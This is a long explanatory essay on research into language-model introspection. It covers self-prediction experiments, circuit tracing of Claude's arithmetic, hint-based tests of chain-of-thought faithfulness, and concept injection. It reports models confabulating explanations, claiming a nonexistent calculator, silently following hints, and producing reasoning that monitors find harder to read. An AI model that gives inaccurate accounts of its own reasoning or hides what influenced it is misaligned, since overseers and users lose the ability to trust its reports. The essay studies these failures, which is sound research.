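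Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer a possible explanation for the code result. The models' initial training text may already have linked unsafe code with talk of danger, so that learning to write such code made talk of danger more likely. Something similar could explain part of Macbeth's case, since people who choose low ceilings also tend to say that they like them. It is harder to see how such a link would supply the relative sizes of five random weights, so the attribute-weight test is stronger evidence than the code result.

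### Why the human and model scores cannot be ranked

Plunkett and colleagues say that the best human correlation, about 0.80, is similar to what their models reached after training. They take this as a sign that models can report attribute weights about as accurately as people can. However, the two scores are different kinds of average and come from different tasks.

The human score is the average of many correlations, each calculated for one person across nine attributes. The model score is a single correlation across 500 points, five attributes for each of 100 shoppers. A person who chose based on size alone and says so contributes a correlation of 1 to the human average. Random attribute weights would rarely produce such an easy case for a model.

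The baselines for outsiders also differ between the two tests. Strangers who had seen the choices reached about 0.63 for homes, while the original models, which had not seen them, reached 0.10 at best. The models' 0.54 therefore looks more impressive than it would on the human task. But the models had learned from choices that followed a formula exactly, and they reached 0.74 only after practice with the correct answers. The people had no practice at reporting, though they could remember some of the choices they had just made.

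People's score was 0.86 for one set of homes and 0.57 for films. If changing the options can make that much difference, a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 between people and models is no evidence about which of them has better self-knowledge. A fair comparison would need the same options, number of attributes and scoring for both.

### Could another model have predicted as much?

A better question is whether a model has an advantage over outsiders, as the human choosers did. The original GPT-4o is a poor outsider for this comparison because it had never seen any choices based on the planted preferences. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) had already tested models against outsiders that had far more information.

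Researchers asked models questions about their own hypothetical answers. For example, a model had to give the second letter of the word it would use to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would answer "Fuji" should say "u". Models also had to predict whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even, or whether they would pick the option that made more money. They had to reply at once, without writing out any reasoning. Researchers could then check each prediction by giving the model the original task.

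At first the models did little better than they would have by always giving the most common answer, so the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 70B on thousands of examples of its own behaviour. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same kind and number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 49.4% to 36.6%, so Llama's advantage in the first comparison was not due to being a better predictor in general. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy in predicting itself.

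In a further experiment, the researchers took a GPT-4o model already trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not retrain it to predict the new behaviour. Its predictions still matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour, 35.4% of the time compared with 21.7%. This resembles the stronger test that Morris and colleagues proposed for people, although the predictions were wrong about two-thirds of the time.

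Binder and colleagues think the models may simulate themselves. A model would work out "Fuji" internally, take the second letter and output only that. This would explain why the models failed on longer answers, such as naming the main character of a story they would write, since a model can't compose a whole story internally before producing its first word. Predicting themselves this way would also be less useful for finding out their reasons. A clerk who imagines a loan file and correctly predicts that he would refuse it might still not know that the postcode would be his reason.

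In an experiment that came closer to asking about reasons, they trained models to predict whether hints or a user asking "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. So Llama's advantage in predicting itself disappeared for the sort of influence that an auditor would want a model to report.

### Comparing a model with its near twin

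Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and design, so GPT-4o may just be bad at predicting a model unlike itself. A model more similar to Llama might have done as well as Llama did. The outsider in this test should therefore be a model as similar to Llama as possible, just as the outsider in a test of people should be the chooser's twin.

Song and colleagues tested this with 21 publicly available models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so the researchers could measure a model's inner preference directly by comparing the probabilities it gave to two sentences that differed in one grammatical detail. They also asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match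 the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, and a model had no extra advantage in matching its own. The match was weak, with no correlation above 0.25, even though most models were good at both tasks. The researchers got the same result when they asked which of two words better continued a text, including with nonsense sentences that had no right answer.

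This undermines the simplest reading of the Llama result, but it doesn't refute it. Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, and models without such training had done badly in the earlier experiment too. They acknowledge that larger, commercial models might behave differently. Their control is also demanding. If twins have nearly the same probabilities, a model that reported its own perfectly would describe its twin's almost as well, leaving only a tiny advantage to detect. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes another negative result, in which models judged their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they judged that of other models.

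*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. A model predicts itself better than it predicts others because it can use the concepts it has learned, and a similar model has similar concepts. Using these concepts gives the model an advantage over most outsiders but does not require it to monitor its own processing.

### Training models to explain their own workings

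Predictions of a model's answers are easier to score than explanations of them, because researchers can run the model and check the answer. To score explanations, they need another source of truth. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the results of interpretability experiments. They fine-tuned copies of a model, and some other models, to predict what these experiments would find in the original.

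One task was to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. If a feature responded to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right description might be "city names". A copy of the model scored 76.2 out of 100 for how closely its descriptions matched the reference ones. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another family, scored 70.3, and a much larger Llama scored 74.1 at best. But an older version of the small Llama scored 77.0, and a version adapted to follow instructions scored 77.1. Close relatives thus did as well as the model itself, which fits what Song and colleagues found, so most of the advantage seems to come from being closely related to the model.

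Another task was about a cause of the model's behaviour. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A" at the end, then removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. They trained a copy of Qwen and a Llama model to predict the result. The copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Qwen without this training was right only 8.9% of the time. It rarely predicted that the hint would make a difference, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint changed the answer in about half the cases. If a user had asked about the hint in those cases, the untrained model would usually have falsely denied its effect.

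The gap between 83.4% and 58.1% is large, and it involves the kind of influence for which Binder and colleagues found no advantage. However, the comparison did not include any close relative of Qwen. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar test using Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size, with true-or-false claims about how a model behaves. In that test, a model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as one trained on its own. The two studies used nearly the same models, so their results probably differ because of the questions. An auditor could not yet rely on an advantage that depends so much on the question.

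The best recent evidence for an advantage comes from models that were not trained to explain themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether explanations help a separate model predict what the explaining model will do. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some of the benefit could come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning. As in the Llama and GPT-4o experiment, though, the other models came from different families, so explanations from a more similar model might have helped just as much.

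### What newer models predict about themselves

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or small ones that researchers can run themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested three newer commercial-scale models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and six smaller ones. They measured how often each model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, showed demographic bias or lied under pressure, among other behaviors. They then asked the models to predict those rates across different situations.

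When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with their behaviour (0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. When the researchers showed them the same questions but asked how "capable AI agents in general" would behave, the answers predicted the model's own behaviour slightly better, at 0.28. The average of what other models said about themselves predicted it better still, at 0.35. The newer models were no more accurate about themselves than the smaller ones.

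The models seem to answer from a general theory of how AI assistants behave, much as the people judging Nisbett and Bellows's job applicant answered from common ideas about what makes someone likeable. The models did answer differently about themselves in one respect, predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than they predicted for AI agents in general.

When models all behave alike, a general theory of AI behaviour predicts each of them well, so it is hard to detect self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much each behaviour varied between models. Behaviour varied a lot on two tests where the models had to carry out tasks under a set of rules. On both, a model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour better than answers about AI in general did (0.11 against −0.09 on one test and 0.22 against 0.02 on the other). But other models' answers about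 themselves predicted that behaviour about as well on one of these tests and better on the other. The tasks also involved long interactions of which the models saw only the start, so even a model with good self-knowledge might have struggled to predict what it would do.

The planted preferences of Macbeth and Thor avoided this problem, because a general theory of AI assistants would not include them. That probably helps explain why Plunkett and colleagues' models did so much better. The questions were also narrower. A model that can report how much ceiling height counts in a choice between flats may still be unable to predict how often it will give in to an insistent user.

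Even a model that outperformed every outsider might not be examining how it reached its answer. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection in a strict sense requires a model to represent its own internal states, not just use them. A model that simulates its answer and reads off the second letter has access that outsiders lack, but it only adds a step to its usual computation. A model's reports of planted preferences might likewise come from facts about itself stored during training, rather than from monitoring a choice as it makes it. Those facts could be accurate for most choices but wrong for a particular one. To distinguish recall of stored facts from monitoring, Singh and colleagues want researchers to combine tests of what models report with evidence from inside the model about how it produces the report.

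## A language model that adds one way and says it added another

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, added 36 and 59. The company's researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer, and compared its report with what they had found inside it.

### Two paths to 95

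Claude had to answer without written working. Lindsey and colleagues found two paths of features active at the same time. One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path contains the answer, but the model combines them and outputs 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

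*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, describes a third path of medium precision, so "two paths" is a simplification. It also explains why the model needs features for pairs of numbers. The input to a feature is a sum of separate contributions, here one from each number. Suppose a single feature detected a total of 5 by responding to both 1+4 and 2+3. Its inputs for those two sums add up to the same amount as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, because the same four contributions are involved. If 1+4 and 2+3 each activate the feature, at least one of 1+3 and 2+4 must too, so the feature will also respond to a total of 4 or 6. The model avoids this with an intermediate step that works like a lookup table, with entries such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9".

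When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it replied that it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens", which is the method schools teach. They also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features, so the explanation and the tracing concern the same calculation.

Claude's account is partly right. The model does combine the 6 and the 9, and like many people, it has memorised the table for one-digit sums. But the researchers found no sign that it carries a 1 or adds the tens as a separate column.

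### How the researchers traced the sum

Models like Claude alternate between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each position. Because of superposition, few of the neurons stand for a single thing. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of the neuron layers, with a penalty for having many units active at once. Because few units are active at once, each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. These units are the features in the account of the sum. The replacement model is the original model with this network in place of its neuron layers. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features.

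The replacement is an imperfect copy. On passages where a small 18-layer model predicted the next word correctly but without great confidence, its best replacement chose the same word half the time. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add a correction wherever the two models differ and take the attention patterns from the original. The corrected version always gives the original's output on that prompt because they built it to do so, but it could still compute that output in a different way.

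An attribution graph is a diagram of how the corrected version processes one prompt. Its points are the input words, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. Each line shows how much one point raised or lowered a later one. A line's strength is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by the weight of the connection, so a feature with an activation of 3 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The contributions arriving at a feature add up to its total input.

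Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. A program removes the points and lines that matter least to the answer. What remains typically has a tenth of the points and explains about 80% of the behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. They recorded the activity of each addition feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so these labels are less open to dispute than most.

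Since the graph describes a substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers intervene in the original. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Ameisen and colleagues tested the sum by reversing the activity of the features for a number ending in 6. Haiku then confidently answered 98, as though the last digits had been 9 and 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such figures.

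The answer 98 doesn't rule out carrying, since the school method also gives 98 for 39 plus 59. Better evidence is that suppressing the last-digit features left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact, and suppressing the rough-size features left the last-digit path intact. A system that added column by column could not compute the tens digit before working out whether to carry.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems. In a list of scientific references, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

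Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those, they think they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and the method can't explain why attention moves one piece of information rather than another. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. The researchers could therefore have missed a carrying mechanism, but that is unlikely, since Ameisen and colleagues point to other teams who found language models adding by similar parallel shortcuts. Other laboratories can also now check the method, because Anthropic released tools for drawing the graphs in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the tools, has published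 replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and others.

### Is the carrying story a confabulation?

Like a person who confabulates, Claude gave an explanation that wasn't based on what had caused its answer. It is unclear whether a model can be sincere, but nothing in the tracing suggests that Claude had a better explanation and withheld it.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. When a training text contains "36+59=95", the training program shifts the weights to make 95 more likely, by whatever method works. When a text explains column addition, the program shifts the weights towards writing similar explanations. It never checks whether the explanation matches the method the model uses. Claude's account of its arithmetic therefore comes from what people have written about how they add.

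Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own acts in much the same way, from shared ideas about causes. An outsider asked how Claude adds would probably also have guessed carrying, so by the standard of an observer control, Claude's answer is no evidence of introspection. The case is less like that of P.S., the split-brain patient, because surgery had cut off his speaking hemisphere from the snow scene. Claude's attention layers can bring information from where it computed the sum to where it writes the explanation, but its training did little to encourage it to use that information.

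Recognising a face is a more ordinary comparison. A woman sees an old classmate and immediately knows who it is. She learned to recognise faces by seeing them and to describe them by talking, and nobody ever corrected her descriptions to match what her brain was doing. If someone asks how she recognised her classmate, she may say "I just knew", which is accurate. She may also say "by her eyes", which could be a confabulation. So a person can be unable to report a process without confabulating. Claude could have written that it didn't know how it had got 95, but it described a process instead.

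People can probably explain how they add better than they can explain their judgments about faces. To add 36 and 59, many adults would add 60 to 36, get 96 and take away 1. They could describe these steps because they attended to the 96, which on Ericsson and Simon's account is the kind of step people can report. Claude's "near 92" was also an intermediate result, but Claude didn't mention it when explaining its method.

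Claude may have answered "How did you get that?" as a pupil would answer a teacher, by showing that 95 is correct, and carrying is a good way to show that. Swati, one of Bortolotti's imagined shoppers, similarly took a question about her motives as a request for a good reason. A single exchange can't show whether Claude was doing this or confabulating, and one sum by one 2024 model can't show how often models misdescribe what they do.

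### Slipping in a hint

Claude gave its explanation after the answer, too late to affect it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and each new word depends on the text so far, so the written steps can be part of what produces the answer. If Claude had written out the steps of carrying first, it might have added that way.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's written reasoning only sometimes matched its internal steps. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku computing the square root of 64, as it had written. Another problem required the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't work out directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In a further version, the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine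 as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the user's answer. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's reasoning led to the new one instead.

Researchers can test for this kind of influence without examining the model's internals. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Suppose the model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of 100 questions, and its reasoning mentions the hint on 10 of those 40. Its faithfulness rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

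This test uses the same logic as the stockings experiment but improves on it. A model can answer the same question with and without the hint, so researchers can usually identify the individual answers that the hint changed.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Miles Turpin and colleagues with introducing the method in 2023. They biased the models by, for example, arranging the answers in the prompts in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the cause.

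Turpin's team tested models that wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked for it. Companies have since trained reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought by default. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two of these models six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a chain's length was not evidence that it was complete.

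Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates also varied with the kind of hint. For instance, models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to a user's opinion. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's overall faithfulness rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it will mention the influence an auditor cares about.

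The rates also depend on the classification method. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Small differences between studies may therefore come from the method rather than the models.

Users may see less than these figures suggest. Young searched for words that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He thinks this is a sign that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. Under either explanation, a loan applicant who got only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

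### What a missing hint proves

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues from such results that a chain of thought (CoT) does not explain how a model reached its decision. In its survey of research papers, about a quarter treated chains of thought as a way to interpret a model, as did 38% of the papers on medical AI.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder at option C, find a good argument for it and choose it for that reason. The written reasoning would then omit one cause and correctly report another, much as Bortolotti's Sylvia was right that she chose the stockings she thought brightest. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false account, but it doesn't apply to the cosine problem, where the graph showed that Haiku didn't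 get its figure by the steps it wrote. An auditor would also want to know about the professor's influence, even if the model did choose C because of the argument.

Hints are artificial, and models may reason more faithfully when a prompt isn't designed to mislead them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too, but at relatively low rates.

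METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) gives a different reply, accepting that chains of thought are incomplete but arguing that they may still be useful. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, suggests thinking of the chain less as a story about the reasoning and more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. A model can take over a hinted answer without writing anything down, just as Haiku could add 36 and 59. In both cases the model could leave the real cause out of the text and still give the same answer. If a task has too many steps to do internally, the model has to write the steps on the scratchpad, where people can read them.

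An experiment by Emmons and colleagues, which Arav Dhoot repeated on 11 models from six families, fits this. He compared hints that simply gave an answer with hints that took some computation to use. The models often followed the simple hints without saying so, but with the hints that needed computation, they did this hardly more often than chance would explain. Low scores on the hint test may therefore come largely from hints that are too easy. The reply has its own critics, however, as in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026).

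### Newer models need to write less

The scratchpad argument applies to fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model had lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can tell what the model did and why.

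OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company measured this when nobody had asked the model to hide anything. Astra performed a task, and a second model read its chain of thought and answered a question about it. In hint tests, the second model had to detect whether an added piece of information had influenced Astra's answer. In other tests, it had to identify which steps Astra had taken, or whether Astra had tried to cheat on a coding task. The second model scored higher for catching real cases and avoiding false alarms.

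Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's chains of thought being shorter, less informative, and more often empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote more, the gap mostly closed. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI as saying that the set of tasks Astra can do with no chain of thought "is greatly expanded". According to Ericsson and Simon, practice has a similar effect on people, so an expert may explain a decision less fully than a beginner.

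On some tasks, longer reasoning didn't close the gap. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave seemingly independent grounds for them. Sol's chain of thought was more informative about this influence, though Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did.

OpenAI has reported a decline, and according to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though it still called the model's reasoning legible and informative. Outsiders can't easily confirm these reports because the companies mostly rely on private tests and don't use a common method. Davies and Bearman want the companies to give qualified third parties access to the full chains of thought,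 and to disclose enough about each model's design to show whether it still needs written reasoning for complex tasks. Researchers have built experimental models that reason in internal states rather than in words. No company has confirmed using such a design in a leading model, but it could make models faster and more capable.

OpenAI released Astra despite the decline, citing tests in which Astra followed security and safety restrictions more reliably than Sol. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, as "deeply worried" by the trend, because monitoring chains of thought "has no good substitute now". OpenAI is trying to reverse the decline in future models and is also investigating monitors that read a model's activations instead of its text.

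## Changing a brain or a network from outside and asking it what happened

A hint in a prompt reaches a model as text. An experimenter can also change the activity inside a model or a brain directly, then ask it what happened. This takes an electrode in a brain and a few lines of code in a network. Either way, the experimenter knows the cause because they supplied it. The human evidence is a by-product of brain surgery, so it comes from small numbers of patients, most with epilepsy or tumours.

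### Patients who blamed the surgeon

Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain operations and apply a weak current to one spot after another to learn which areas they must not damage. Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, did this with over 400 patients between 1928 and 1947. In his 1975 book *The Mystery of the Mind*, he recalled that when his electrode made a patient's hand move, he often asked the patient about it. Patients invariably said that Penfield had done it.

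Penfield's patients were right that the surgeon had caused their movements, but they may not have needed introspection to know it. If someone's hand jumps while a surgeon is holding an electrode to his brain, anyone in the room would blame the surgeon. The patient might also have noticed that he had not intended to move, which a bystander could not know. Penfield's recollection doesn't show whether the patients relied on the circumstances, the missing intention, or both.

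Penfield's patients were less reliable about the cause of what they heard. W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* describes one who heard a Beethoven symphony when Penfield stimulated a region near the primary hearing area. The music was so realistic that the patient accused Penfield of secretly turning on a radio. The patient believably reported hearing music but was wrong about where it came from.

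### Looking for slippers

José Delgado, a physiologist at Yale, left electrodes in patients' brains for days or weeks so he could stimulate their brains while they sat in a chair or lay in bed. In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), he described a patient who, under stimulation, turned his head and slowly moved his body as if looking for something. Delgado repeated the stimulation six times over two days. The patient always regarded the movement as his own and gave a reason for it, such as looking for his slippers or hearing a noise.

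Delgado could not tell whether the current had produced a movement that the patient then justified or a hallucination that made him look around. If the current made the patient hear a noise, "I heard a noise" was a faithful explanation. Writers often leave out this possibility and retell the case as pure confabulation, like the split-brain patient's story about the shovel.

Another of Delgado's patients clenched his fist under stimulation even when he tried to resist, and remarked that the doctor's electricity was "stronger than my will". That conflict gave him a clue that the first patient lacked, since turning one's head in a hospital room doesn't go against anything one is trying to do.

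The neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported a clearer case in *Nature* in 1998. They were looking for the source of epileptic seizures in a 16-year-old girl, A.K. As Discover's *The Biology of . . . Humor* recounts, she laughed whenever Fried stimulated an area of her left frontal lobe less than an inch square. According to The Independent's *The secrets of mirth control*, she also felt amused, and each time Fried asked her why, she named whatever she was looking at. When she was looking at the surgeons, she told them, "You guys are just so funny, standing around like that."

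A.K. was right that she was amused but wrong about why. Still, the surgeons may really have looked funny to her once the current had put her in that mood. If so, she resembles Bortolotti's Sylvia, who truthfully reports that the stockings looked brighter but doesn't know why.

Sugano, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Laughter as a Subject and a Tool for Interdisciplinary Investigations*, review a study of patients stimulated in a different region, the anterior cingulate cortex. These patients also felt joy, but they described an urge to laugh that they could neither control nor explain. So people don't always invent a reason when they don't know the cause, and A.K. is only one patient.

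### Intending without moving, and moving without knowing

Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, separated the intention to move from the movement. They stimulated the brains of seven patients during awake surgery. A current in the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move the hand, arm or foot on the opposite side of the body. A current in the same region on the left made them want to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, patients believed that they had made these movements, but muscle recordings showed no activity.

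Stimulating the premotor region, further forward, had the opposite result. Patients moved their mouths or limbs but firmly denied having moved. Desmurget and colleagues concluded that the feeling of intending and making a movement comes from parietal activity before the movement, rather than from the movement itself.

These patients had brain tumours, which could have altered how their brains worked, but according to Discover, the tumour was far from the stimulated areas in all but one patient. A later study, *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, supports the premotor result. Patients carried out a hand task and reported on how it was going while surgeons stimulated their brains. Stimulating either the premotor cortex or an area that processes touch stopped the hand, but only premotor stimulation left patients unaware that it had stopped. The interruption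 alone therefore can't explain why they failed to notice.

The commentary *Free will debates* objects that nobody tested whether patients could distinguish intentions produced by the current from their own. If they could, artificial intentions would be a poor guide to ordinary ones. Researchers have asked language models a version of this question.

### Adding a thought to a model

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who also led the study of how Claude adds, tested nine Claude models using a method he called concept injection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in October 2025, reports the results.

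To find the activation pattern for a concept such as bread, he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which removed whatever all such requests have in common. Real patterns have thousands of numbers, but suppose three of the activations are 5, 1 and 4 for bread, and average 3, 1 and 1 for other words. The pattern for bread is then 2, 0 and 3. To inject it at strength 2, he adds 4, 0 and 6 to the same three activations while the model is working on something else.

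Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he injected a pattern, starting just before the question and continuing while the model answered. A second model graded the answers. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before it named the concept, and then name the right one. The report had to come first because a model that had already written about bread for no reason could have inferred from its own text that something was wrong, as any reader could.

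| Test of Claude Opus 4.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept injected at the best layer and strength | Detected and named in about 20% of trials |
| Nothing injected | No false alarms in 100 trials |
| Random numbers injected, at a much higher strength | Injection noticed in 9 of 100 trials |
| Concept injected, with permission to talk about any concept if nothing was detected | Detected in 18% of 50 trials |
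| Concept injected, with no explanation of the experiment | Signs of awareness in 2 of 50 trials |

A success rate of 20% is low, but an outsider who read only the question could not have known whether Lindsey had injected anything, let alone the concept of bread. The experiment therefore had a stronger control for what an observer could infer than most tests of human self-reports have had.

Two simpler explanations also fail. To test whether the injection made the model more likely to say yes to anything, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose right answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. The injection might instead have pushed the model to mention bread, and claiming to detect a thought was the easiest way to do so. But the model claimed to detect a thought about as often when it could talk about a concept of its choice anyway.

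Success depended on how strongly and where he injected the pattern. Weak injections usually went undetected, while very strong ones made the answers incoherent. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In later layers, an injection sometimes led the model to mention the concept without detecting the injection. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

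Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the test, had the highest success rates. Among the others, more capable models were not consistently better. Models without the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant often claimed to detect thoughts when there were none, and their correct detections never outnumbered these false alarms.

Even a successful answer could contain made-up details. After Lindsey injected a pattern for text in capital letters into Opus 4.1, the model correctly related it to loudness or shouting, but also called it "overly intense". He had no evidence that this second description reflected anything inside the model, and thought the wording of the prompt had probably suggested it.

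### Making a model own a word it never chose

Lindsey also tested whether he could make a model accept an inserted word as its own. He gave it a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually replied that the word was an accident. He then repeated the conversation, but injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations before the inserted answer. The model more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

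This resembles the card trick with faces, in which people explained choices they had not made, but Lindsey could also manipulate the evidence the model used to decide whether the word was its own. Injecting bread after the false answer did not have the same effect, so the model seems to have used its earlier activations rather than just judging whether the word fitted the sentence. The model did have access to those activations, which is why changing them could make it wrongly accept the word as its own. Similarly, a current in the parietal cortex convinced Desmurget's patients that they had moved when they had not.

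### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

When Opus 4.1 reports an injected thought about bread, it may have recognised the thought, or it may have registered only that its activations were abnormal, with the injected pattern then pushing it towards the word "bread" when it had to name something. Lindsey suggested the second possibility himself. He thought the surprising step was noticing the injection, since models generally talk about injected concepts.

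*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with large open-source models and found that they could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked inside openly available models for the mechanism that detects an injected concept. They found features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that make the model answer "no" by default. Mostly separate features in later layers identify the concept, which explains how a model can correctly report that it detected something but name the wrong concept. Macar reports that the models detected injections at modest rates with no false alarms, across different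 prompts and formats. The ability was absent before the models' assistant training and emerged during the stage that compares better and worse answers to the same request.

In Lindsey's test, however, random numbers were much less effective than real concepts at setting off the alarm, so his models seem to have been more sensitive to meaningful disturbances. Reporting only that something odd affected a decision still counts as introspection, but it gives an auditor much less than she would want and would tell a loan applicant little.

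Models also never encounter injection during training, so the ability to detect it must have developed for some other purpose. Lindsey did not establish what that purpose was or whether models notice disturbances that arise in ordinary use.

### The part of a model that it can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues looked for the internal states that a model is ready to put into words, instead of adding a thought and seeing whether the model could report it.

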